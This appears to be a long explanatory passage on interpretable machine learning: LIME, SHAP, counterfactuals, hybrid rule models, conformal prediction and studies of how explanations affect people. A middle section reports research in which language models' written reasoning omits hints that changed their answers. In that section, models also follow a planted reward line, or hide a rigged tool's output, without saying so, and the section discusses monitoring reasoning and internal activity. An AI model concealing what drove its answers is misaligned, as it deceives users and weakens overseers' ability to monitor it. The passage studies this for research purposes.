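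LIME is good at exposing faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The words LIME highlighted included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-out posts had the same pattern, so the accuracy test couldn't reveal the problem. Once LIME had highlighted the word, anyone could confirm the problem by counting how often it appeared in each class.

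The method fails when the chosen parts of the input cannot represent the model's reason for a prediction. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", for example, no single patch of the image explains the label. The method also fails when the model's output is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, because no straight line fits it there. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the software can measure how well the line fits the variations it generates, so a developer can at least detect the second problem.

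### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a method that takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. It uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised to share a team's winnings among its members.

The calculation introduces the applicant's facts one at a time and records how the expected prediction changes. The expected prediction starts at 13%, before any of her facts are known. Borrowers with a late payment average (10 + 30)/2 = 20%, so introducing that fact first adds 7 percentage points, and her high debt then adds 10. In the opposite order, high debt adds 6 points and the late payment adds 11. SHAP averages each fact's contribution across the two orders.

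| Order | Late payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment first | +7 | +10 |
| High debt first | +11 | +6 |
| SHAP value (average) | +9 | +8 |

The values add up exactly: 13 + 9 + 8 = 30. For any number of features, the SHAP value of feature i is

the average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where S is the set of features revealed before i and v(S) is the expected prediction given only those features. Twenty features have more than a million possible sets S, so software relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

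Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing a prediction among features has three properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature contributes nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. LIME's usual settings violate the first or third property, but one choice of weights makes its regression produce SHAP values.

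The SHAP values add up correctly, but they can still be hard to use. An applicant who reads "late payment: +9" may expect her risk to be 21% without the late payment, but in the table it is 8%. A late payment adds 6 points for a borrower with low debt and 22 for one with high debt. SHAP splits this interaction equally between the two features, so the explanation doesn't show that the combination was the problem.

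### Counterfactuals and surrogate models

A counterfactual explanation answers her question directly. A program searches for the smallest change to her record that would bring the model's prediction below 11%, and here it finds two. The model would have predicted 8% if she had no late payment, or 10% if her debt were low, and the bank would have approved the loan in either case.

Several changes to a rejected loan applicant's data might each have led the model to approve her, and the one the program suggests depends on how it measures the size of a change. She cannot undo a late payment, so a useful search has to be limited to facts she can alter. Even then, the program may lower her debt without changing her savings, although paying off the debt from savings would reduce both. The suggested change is also no longer guaranteed to work once the bank retrains the model.

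A surrogate model describes the black box as a whole. The developer trains a simple model, such as a short tree or an additive model, to imitate the black box's outputs instead of predicting the real outcomes. In the example, the best additive surrogate starts at 0% and adds 14 points for a late payment and 12 for high debt. It reproduces 84% of the variance in the black box's predictions, but it predicts 14% for borrowers with only a late payment and 12% for those with only high debt. It would therefore refuse both groups, which make up half of all borrowers, while the black box approves them.

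### Correlated features and impossible inputs

The two facts in the example were independent, but in real loan records income, debt and payment history are correlated. A method that hides a feature has to replace it with something, and when features are correlated there are two defensible ways to choose the replacement.

The marginal version of SHAP, also called interventional, fills the gap with values from the general population, regardless of what else is known about the applicant. This can produce unrealistic applicants, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year-old bank account. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, point out that the model has seen few or no such cases in training, so its outputs for them may be badly wrong, yet these outputs can count as much as those for realistic cases. LIME's random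 variations have the same problem.

The conditional version fills in the missing values from people who share the applicant's known facts. This keeps the inputs realistic, but *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that a feature the model never uses can then get credit. Suppose a model predicts 30% for anyone with a late payment and 10% for everyone else, ignoring debt. Half of borrowers have a late payment, and 90% of those have high debt, compared with 10% of the rest. For an applicant with both, the marginal version assigns +10 points to the late payment and 0 to debt. In the conditional version, her high debt alone raises the expected prediction from 20% to 28%, because people with high debt probably have a late payment too. Averaged over both orders of adding the two features, the late payment gets +6 points and debt gets +4.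 The bank would be telling her that her debt counted against her, although the model doesn't use it.

Specialists disagree about which version to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend the marginal version for almost every purpose, while Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional one for risk management. The marginal version seems better for an applicant who wants to know what the model used, provided the model gives sensible outputs for unusual inputs. An analyst who wants to know which facts carry information about the prediction has more reason to use the conditional version.

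Many users never make this choice. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of a widely used SHAP program for tree models default to the marginal version, which can inflate the importance of correlated features. Users also can't rely on how clear an explanation seems. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a third version clearest, though it fills in every hidden feature separately and so creates even more combinations of features that no real person could have.

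Correlation between features also makes explanations unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income. If a bank retrains it 20 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, SHAP can rank income first in about half of the runs and the debt ratio first in the others. They found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

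They also gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. When two features carry much the same information, training can produce one good model that relies mainly on the first and another that relies mainly on the second. A ranking faithful to both models has to change between them, so a stable ranking has to misdescribe one of them or declare a tie. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where they occur. This suits a bank that wants to know which features matter in general, but the average may not describe the particular model that refused an applicant.

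An interpretable model has the same instability, since retraining can change its terms too, but those terms still describe exactly what the current version does.

### Conflicting and misleading explanations

Developers often apply several explanation methods to the same prediction and get different explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had seen methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing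 a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong. LIME gave the late payment 18.8 and SHAP gave it 9 because LIME's number is a slope and SHAP's is a share of a difference. The two numbers can even have opposite signs and both be correct. If risk falls until age 50 and then rises slowly, a 55-year-old's age may lower her risk compared with the average borrower, while each further year raises it.

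Some explanation methods show which inputs a model uses, while others show which inputs make its predictions more accurate. Molnar and colleagues trained boosted trees on 20 columns of random numbers to predict another random number. SHAP correctly showed that the model used many of the columns. Permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy drops on new data when a column is shuffled, correctly showed that none of them helped. A scientist who read the SHAP values as evidence about the world would have wrongly concluded that some of the columns influenced the target.

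Someone can also design a model so that its explanations look sound but are misleading. LIME and marginal SHAP query the model on artificial records, which a second model can often tell apart from real ones. A dishonest lender could therefore use race to decide real applications but switch to income whenever a record looks artificial. The explanation would then mostly describe decisions based on income. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues showing that both methods can be manipulated to hide discrimination.

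Accidental errors in an explanation are harder to detect because the true basis for a black box's predictions is unknown. In the heart-attack survey, where an explainable boosting machine supplied the true feature importances, LIME found only about six of the ten most important features.

### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026) proposed a way to test explanations without knowing the true reasons for a model's outputs. An explanation that accurately describes how a model uses its features should contain enough information to predict those outputs.

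They compared LIME and SHAP with two methods that draw one curve per feature. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows what the average prediction would be if every person in the data had a given value of the feature. Accumulated local effects (ALE) build a similar curve from small changes to the feature among people who already have nearby values, which avoids most impossible combinations of feature values.

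To turn SHAP into curves as well, they calculated SHAP values for many training cases, divided the cases into 20 groups by the value of a feature, and averaged that feature's SHAP values in each group. For LIME, they also multiplied each slope by the distance between the person's value and the average. For the refused applicant, this gives 18.8 × 0.5 = 9.4 and 16.8 × 0.5 = 8.4, close to SHAP's 9 and 8. They then added up the curves, fitting only the overall level, and compared the totals with the black box's predictions on unseen cases.

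The score is R², which is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for a copy no better than always predicting the average, and negative for a worse one. The study covered 13 real datasets of 270 to 8,192 rows and four kinds of black box (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines). It split each dataset into training and test data in 20 ways. The last column below shows the score when each curve could also be scaled by a fitted factor.

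| Method | R² against the black box | R² after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

Most of LIME's deficit arises because its software shrinks the slopes towards zero, so it describes the relative sizes of effects much better than their absolute sizes. SHAP's lead depends on correlation between features. Selbæk and Hammer proved that when features are independent, adding up PDP curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model, and PDP beat SHAP by 0.005 in their artificial datasets with independent features. On tree models, the marginal version of SHAP and a version closer to the conditional one scored almost identically, so the dispute over which to use may matter less for average behaviour than for single applicants.

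Deliberately damaging the explanations by shuffling the values along each curve reduced SHAP's score from 0.798 to −0.416, so the test does respond to what an explanation contains. Several established quality scores failed this check. Two that reward explanations for concentrating on few features rated the shuffled version better about two times in three. A third, called infidelity, usually did the same. A good score on one of these measures is therefore little evidence that a vendor's explanations are faithful.

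#### What the black box adds

Eight of the datasets had yes-or-no outcomes. For these, Selbæk and Hammer also measured how well each predictor ranked the real outcomes.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the outcome | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from PDP | 0.890 |
| Linear model on the original columns | 0.883 |
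| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

They take these results as evidence against Rudin's advice, but not conclusive evidence. The black box was 0.017 more accurate than the additive model, and the curves rebuilt from SHAP were nearly as informative about the outcome as the additive model. On this reading, a bank that explains a black box keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of the information an interpretable model would have provided.

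But the same numbers also support fitting the additive model directly. A bank that wants one curve per feature would get slightly better predictions from that model than from the SHAP curves, and would know that the curves are exactly what the model uses. The black box's advantage comes from interactions, which the curves leave out. The comparison also omits additive models with pair terms, which might have closed some of the gap.

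A more basic objection is that recovering predictions does not show that any given decision was explained correctly. If two applicants have the same income and a program swaps their SHAP values for income, the curve doesn't change because it averages those values, but both applicants receive the wrong explanation. Correlated inputs can also hide errors. A curve for debt would still predict the outputs of the model that ignored debt fairly well, because most borrowers with high debt have late payments.

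SHAP values also aren't guaranteed to be right just because they add up to the prediction. Selbæk and Hammer warn against a tempting variant of their test that estimates a new prediction from the SHAP totals of similar cases, because invented contributions with the right totals would pass it just as well.

Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their test measures how much information an explanation carries, not whether anyone can understand it. They also removed one dataset because PDP failed so badly on one model that it dominated the averages, so the reported results look somewhat more uniform than they would in practice. The study is good evidence for using SHAP to describe how a model behaves on average. For explaining a single refusal, a counterfactual that the bank has checked on the model itself is safer.

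### A language model's stated reasons

Language models can explain their answers in plain words, and many now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. This text is itself an output and may not fully record the computation, because the network can also reach an answer through internal steps that never appear in the text.

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by changing the input and, when the answer changes, checking whether the explanation mentions the change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

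*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports a similar result. When asked for a random odd number, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 always gave one. When the researchers added to the instructions a line of code that assigned a reward to even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. In another test, the model had to do a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported the right answer, 491, but didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number, so a user would have assumed that 491 came from the tool.

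Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring, especially on hard tasks where a model needs the text to keep track of intermediate results, but it may be becoming less useful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

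### Reading a model's internal activity

The alternative is to examine the numbers inside the network while it works. A simple tool is a probe, a small model trained to recover a known quantity from those numbers. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) applied probes to TabPFN v2, a pretrained network for tables, using data that followed the formula z = a × b + c. A probe could recover the product a × b from the network's middle layers, which suggests that the network calculates the product before adding c.

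A single probe failed to recover the coefficients of simple linear formulas across many separate datasets, because the network encoded the coefficients differently for each dataset. A bank therefore couldn't rely on one probe for every new table. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network, which may not use it.

A probe can detect only what its designer thought to look for. Anthropic's Jacobian lens is more open-ended. It estimates how activity in a middle layer affects later outputs and uses that estimate to list words for the concepts represented there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy measurements and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

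#### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went further and translated internal activity into full sentences. Their tool consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first receives the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one point in a text and writes a description of it. The second reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. To keep the descriptions readable, both copies first learn from ordinary summaries of the text. After training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the numbers.

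This fidelity test is much like Selbæk and Hammer's and has a similar weakness, because a description can support a good reconstruction and still contain false statements. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such false claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly the same during training even as reconstruction improved. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more often true.

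The team could check claims about the text against the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify, so they tested some by intervening on the model. In one test, the model was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions indicated that it was already preparing to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and related words to match, converted the edited description back into numbers, and used the difference to alter the model's state. The second line changed as intended about half the time. In the odd-number experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made the model give odd numbers more often. These results show that the descriptions capture something the model uses, but not that every sentence in them is correct.

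The tool has also helped find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as though the user's real language were Russian. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. As with LIME and the message headers, the researchers needed the explanation only to suggest where to look, because they could confirm the fault independently.

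In a December 2026 update, Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly because its written reasoning may come to reveal less.

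## Combining an interpretable model with a black box

A hybrid model pairs a small interpretable model, usually a list of rules, with a black box. Each case goes to the rules first. If a rule applies, it decides the case and is the exact and complete reason for the decision. If no rule applies, the black box decides and no reason is available. Post-hoc explanations, by contrast, are available for every decision but may be wrong.

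This pays off when the black box's advantage comes from a minority of the cases. Suppose a bank's black box errs on 6% of loan applications. Rules can decide the easier 70% with an error rate of 4.5%, while the black box keeps the other 30%, on which it errs 10% of the time. The total error is

0.70 × 4.5% + 0.30 × 10% = 6.15%.

The bank gets exact reasons for 70% of its decisions but makes 15 more mistakes per 10,000 applications. The increase is small because the black box was hardly better on the easy cases. Its error rate on those cases must have been about 4.3% for its overall rate to be 6%.

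### The accuracy-coverage curve

*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) introduced hybrid rule sets. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) added a version for linear models, which uses two thresholds. Using its points table, for example, the bank could approve applications with 75 points or more, refuse those with 45 or fewer, and let the black box decide the rest.

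For rules, training minimises

error of the whole system + α₁ × complexity − α₂ × coverage.

Complexity is the number of conditions in the rules, and coverage is the share of cases they decide. The reward α₂ sets how much extra error the developer will accept for each additional explained decision. At α₂ = 0.04, the rules replace the black box on a group of cases if that adds fewer than four mistakes per hundred of those cases.

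Raising the reward traces a curve. For example, we can ignore complexity and divide the bank's harder applications into two groups. In the first group, which is 20% of all applications, the rules would err 13% of the time and the black box 9%. In the second, which is 10% of all applications, the rules would err 24% of the time and the black box 12%.

| Reward α₂ | Share decided by rules | Total error |
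|---|---|---|
| Below 0.002 | 0% | 6.00% |
| 0.003 to 0.04 | 70% | 6.15% |
| 0.04 to 0.12 | 90% | 6.95% |
| Above 0.12 | 100% | 8.15% |

The last 30% of explanations cost 2 percentage points, over thirteen times as much as the first 70%.

Wang and Lin found curves of different shapes on four real datasets. Accuracy in predicting income from census records stayed almost flat until the rules decided half of the cases. Accuracy fell steadily from the start in predicting whether customers would accept a coupon or whether police would frisk someone they had stopped. On data from a juvenile delinquency survey, two rules decided 80% of the cases, and the hybrid was 90.6% accurate, compared with 90.4% for the black box alone. The difference is about two people in the test set, so it is better treated as a tie.

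Adjusting the reward for coverage can miss good compromises. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) gives an example with seven cases and a perfect black box. A tree with one split can decide every case and make three errors, leave three cases to the black box and make two, leave four and make one, or leave all seven and make none. If each case left to the black box counts as λ errors, which is equivalent to rewarding coverage, leaving three cases gives a total of 2 + 3λ. This is better than leaving none only if λ is below 1/3, and better than leaving four only if λ is above 1, so no value of λ selects it. A developer who may leave at most three decisions unexplained, and who chooses the tree by adjusting λ, would end up with three errors instead of two.

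*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) lets the developer set a minimum coverage, the share of cases decided by the interpretable rules. It extends CORELS, a search algorithm for optimal rule lists, to find the best list that meets this minimum. On two census datasets, the rules could decide about 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy. On the COMPAS records, three rules decided 43% of cases, and the hybrid predicted reoffending better than the black box alone, probably because short rules overfit less.

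Ferry and colleagues also tried training the rules first, which lets the black box specialise in the cases the rules don't cover. Giving those cases extra weight improved its accuracy on them by up to 2.3 percentage points. The drawback is that the algorithm has to choose the rules without knowing which cases the black box will get right.

### Recent hybrids and a choice for the user

Schwartz and colleagues replace the rule list with a decision tree whose leaves either predict or defer to the black box. Their simplest method grows an ordinary tree and then converts some of its leaves to defer. Suppose 100 training cases reach a leaf, where the tree makes 15 errors and the black box would make 9. With a penalty of λ = 0.05 per deferred case, deferring gives a total of 9 + 100 × 0.05 = 14, which is lower than 15, so the leaf defers.

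On 15 datasets, this method did about as well on average as two methods that took the black box into account while building the tree. Its average accuracy was 85.4% when the tree had to decide at least a quarter of the cases, 85.1% at half and 83.9% at three quarters, so most of the loss again came at high coverage.

The team also applied the method to photographs of 200 bird species. A network first detects 112 named concepts, such as a hooked beak, in each photograph. A tree then either names the species from those concepts or defers to a second network that works directly from the pixels. The hybrid was as accurate as an existing concept bottleneck model, which is a modest standard, and the tree decided 57% of cases. The explanations start from the concepts, so they do not show why the first network detected a hooked beak.

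In all these systems, the developer decides in advance which cases get an explanation. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, let the user choose between the rule's prediction and the black box's for any case a rule covers. In their credit example, one rule explains 40% of decisions with a 0.2% loss of accuracy, two rules explain 70% with a 0.3% loss, and a complete list explains all of them with a 2.8% loss. This suits a loan officer who needs reasons only for contested cases. But she could also choose a prediction for reasons unrelated to explanation, so a bank would need to record her choices.

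### Who gets the unexplained decisions

In the bank example, the black box decides 30% of applications but accounts for nearly half of the error (3.00 of 6.15 percentage points). The applicants most likely to have a mistake to contest therefore get no exact reason for their decision. Wang and Lin suggest applying a post-hoc method to these cases, but its explanations may well be least faithful here, because simple rules could not handle these cases.

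The unexplained cases may also come mainly from particular groups. A developer can check by calculating coverage for each group on held-out data. If the rules decide 76% of 800 applications from one group and 46% of 200 from another, overall coverage is still 70%, but coverage differs between the groups by 30 percentage points. She should also compare error rates between groups, separately for the rules and the black box, because equal coverage does not guarantee equal accuracy.

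*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the share of cases decided by interpretable rules, rather than the black box, differs by age, sex and race. The study used three datasets and four training methods, and retrained each method thousands of times on resampled data. The gap between groups was usually largest when the rules decided between 25% and 75% of cases, which is where a hybrid is most useful. In several settings it approached 100 percentage points, meaning that rules decided nearly all of one group's cases and almost none of another's. With one method, rules generally decided a smaller share of cases for African-American defendants in the COMPAS data than for other defendants.

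The team then made two of the methods reject any rule list with a gap above 5 points in the training data. This greatly reduced the gap on new data and barely changed accuracy. But it did not make coverage less arbitrary for individuals. One hybrid might use a rule for a person while an equally accurate hybrid used the black box for the same person.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Selective prediction divides cases by the model's confidence instead of by readable rules. The model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's "reject option" of 1970. If a manual review costs a fifth as much as a mistake, a bank should review every application on which the model has more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

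Letting a black box abstain when its confidence is low makes it safer to use but no easier to interpret, and the method depends on the confidence scores. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists five reasons why such systems fall short, including random outcomes, models too simple for the task, and scores that rank cases in the wrong order.

Ranking cases poorly by confidence can harm a group even as average accuracy improves. Suppose a model is wrong about 20 of 100 applicants from a small group and is confident in 15 of those mistakes. It passes 40 applicants to an officer, including the other five mistakes. It gets 15 of the remaining 60 wrong, so its error rate for the group rises from 20% to 25%. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that gaps between groups can widen this way, but that selective prediction can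 work well if the model is already equally accurate for all groups.

Groups can also differ in how often the model abstains. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty is concentrated in groups with little training data, so their members may wait for manual review more often. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports an audit of models that track what students know. With overall abstention set at 20%, the rate was 19–22% for every gender, but 15–18% for younger students and 22–29% for older ones. A separate threshold for each group would even out the rates. A bank could also abuse abstention deliberately, using "uncertainty" as a pretext for sending unwanted applicants to a slow queue.

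The outcome also depends on the person who receives the case. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians made treatment decisions alone, with all of an AI model's predictions, or with potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding them reduced the overall harm from relying on the model but increased false negatives. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as reassurance. The researchers chose which predictions to withhold using the true diagnoses, with some noise added, whereas a real system would have to choose without knowing the diagnoses.

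### Sets of answers with a stated success rate

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any model, including a black box.

The bank first sets aside, say, 99 past loans that were not used in training. For each loan, it calculates the model's error, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome. It then takes the 90th smallest of these 99 errors. If that is 0.65, the set for each future loan will include every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.35.

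- At a 20% probability of default, the set contains only "repays".
- At 45%, it contains both outcomes, and the bank can pass the application to an officer.
- At 80%, it contains only "defaults".

The 90% rate follows from a counting argument. If a new loan comes from the same population as the 99 old ones, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, and in those cases the set contains the true outcome. The rate doesn't depend on how good the model is, although a poor model will produce more sets with both outcomes. The guarantee can fail under distribution shift, when the population changes.

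For a numerical outcome, the set is a range. *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026), which predicts health measures from movement data, adds the same margin above and below each prediction. It bases the margin on the errors on the set-aside cases.

#### Why the average can mislead

The guarantee holds on average over everyone. If the sets are right for 92.5% of a majority that makes up 80% of applicants, and for 80% of the remaining applicants, the overall rate is 0.8 × 92.5% + 0.2 × 80% = 90%. The bank meets its target, but the sets are wrong more than twice as often for the smaller group. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found similar shortfalls for men and older people in the heart-attack survey.

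The usual remedy, Mondrian conformal prediction, repeats the calculation separately for each group, so it needs enough past cases in every group. At a 90% target, a group with fewer than nine set-aside cases gives no usable threshold, and its sets must include every possible answer. Small groups also cause problems in practice. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease predictions, one standard procedure left 44% of high-risk subgroups below their target. A more elaborate method corrected the shortfall but gave wider ranges for rare clinical groups.

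Mondrian calibration also requires groups that do not overlap, but a regulator might ask about groups that do, such as women and people over 60. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to overlapping groups. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) cites proofs that, without assumptions about the data, no method can extend it to every possible combination of inputs, and therefore to every individual. A 90% set therefore does not guarantee that a particular applicant has a 90% chance of receiving a correct one.

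### Distilling a black box

A developer can also train an interpretable model to reproduce a black box's predictions and then discard the black box, which is called distillation. A surrogate model is trained the same way, but it only explains a black box that still makes the decisions, so any mismatch between the two is an error in the explanation. Because a distilled model makes the decisions itself, its reasons are exact, and the developer only has to judge its accuracy on real outcomes.

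Schwartz and colleagues cite early work by Craven and Shavlik, who extracted rules and decision trees from trained neural networks in the 1990s. A tree trained on real data soon has too few cases left in each branch to choose the next split well. One advantage of extracting the tree from a black box is that a developer can use the black box to label as many invented cases as she likes.

Distillation does not remove the limits of the simpler form, though. In the earlier example with two features and a pair term, suppose the developer fits the model with the pair term and then fits an additive model to its predictions for the same cases. The additive model will have the same coefficients, and so the same error, as one fitted directly to the data.

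Distillation is more promising when the black box draws on information that is not in the training data. For example, if a network was pretrained on other tables, some of what it learned from them may carry over to a readable model trained on its predictions.

### Using a black box only during development

Instead of copying the black box, a developer can use it to find out what her readable model is missing. Take the earlier black box that predicted default from late payments and high debt. Its best additive surrogate predicted 0%, 14%, 12% and 26% for the four kinds of borrower, whereas the black box predicted 4%, 10%, 8% and 30%. The differences are +4, −4, −4 and +4 points, the pattern that an interaction between two features leaves behind. A model with one extra line for the combination reproduces the black box exactly:

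risk = 4% + 6% × (late payment) + 4% × (high debt) + 16% × (both).

The bank can then use this formula and retire the black box.

If the data had hundreds of columns, she would look for pairs of features that explain much of the difference between the two models. If no pair does, the black box may be using a feature she has not built yet. She could also look at the cases that a hybrid's rules leave to the black box.

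Any term or column found this way needs testing on data that neither model has seen, because black boxes also pick up chance patterns. Copying such a pattern into a readable model would repeat the mistake.

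## How explanations affect the people who use them

In many experiments, explanations have mostly improved decisions much less than their designers hoped. People who choose an interpretable model, or who explain an opaque one, usually expect better decisions. For example, they expect a loan officer who sees the reasons for a score to follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

### What the experiments measure

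Researchers measure up to four outcomes. Simulation is how well a person can predict the model's output for a new case. Error detection is whether they notice when the model is badly wrong. Reliance is how often they follow the model, and they can err by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). Decision quality is the accuracy of their final decisions. A person can do well on one outcome and badly on another. For example, an officer might predict exactly what score a model will give an applicant and still not notice that the score is badly wrong.

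*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) points out that earlier studies credited explanations with improving decisions even though the model alone would have done better. In one of those studies, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time when shown the model's predictions and explanations, but the model alone was right 87% of the time. To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare people who see it with people who see the same prediction without it.

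### A readable model with the same predictions

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) kept the predictions fixed and changed only how much of the model people saw. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its output.

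In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments from Manhattan's Upper West Side. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model were more accurate than a control group without one, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its predictions.

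The last two apartments tested whether participants could detect the model's errors. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. Participants who saw the coefficients had the information they needed to spot the mistake, but they corrected the inflated prediction less than those who did not see them. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

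Two more experiments tested possible causes. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning whenever an apartment had an odd combination of rooms. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers overloaded people and drew their attention away from the apartment. They also suspected anchoring, because participants who understood the model had just written down an accurate guess of its inflated prediction. But the effect still appeared in the fourth experiment, which left out that guess, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation.

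The remedies are easy to implement. A bank could flag unusual applications, ask officers for their own judgement before showing them the score, and show the model's details only on request. Only the flagging of unusual applications was tested directly here.

### Explanations that persuade

Bansal and colleagues wanted tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 in each group passed the screening and finished. Some judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive. Others answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. The model was RoBERTa, an early language model, and every assisted group saw its answer and confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was highlighted words chosen by LIME or a researcher. For the law questions,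 it was a sentence or two of argument written by a researcher.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights, a difference that was not significant. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either, so LIME's faults cannot explain the result.

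The averages don't show that, on beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose the model is right on 42 of 50 reviews. Without explanations, a reader accepts 40 of the right answers and corrects 4 of the 8 wrong ones, for a total of 44. With explanations, she accepts 41 and corrects 3, which is also 44. Her accuracy is unchanged, but she misses one more of the mistakes she was there to catch.

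People still liked the explanations. On beer reviews, 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence said its help was useful, compared with 70% of those who saw the best-liked explanations. Those explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, but a vendor who measures satisfaction would conclude that they work.

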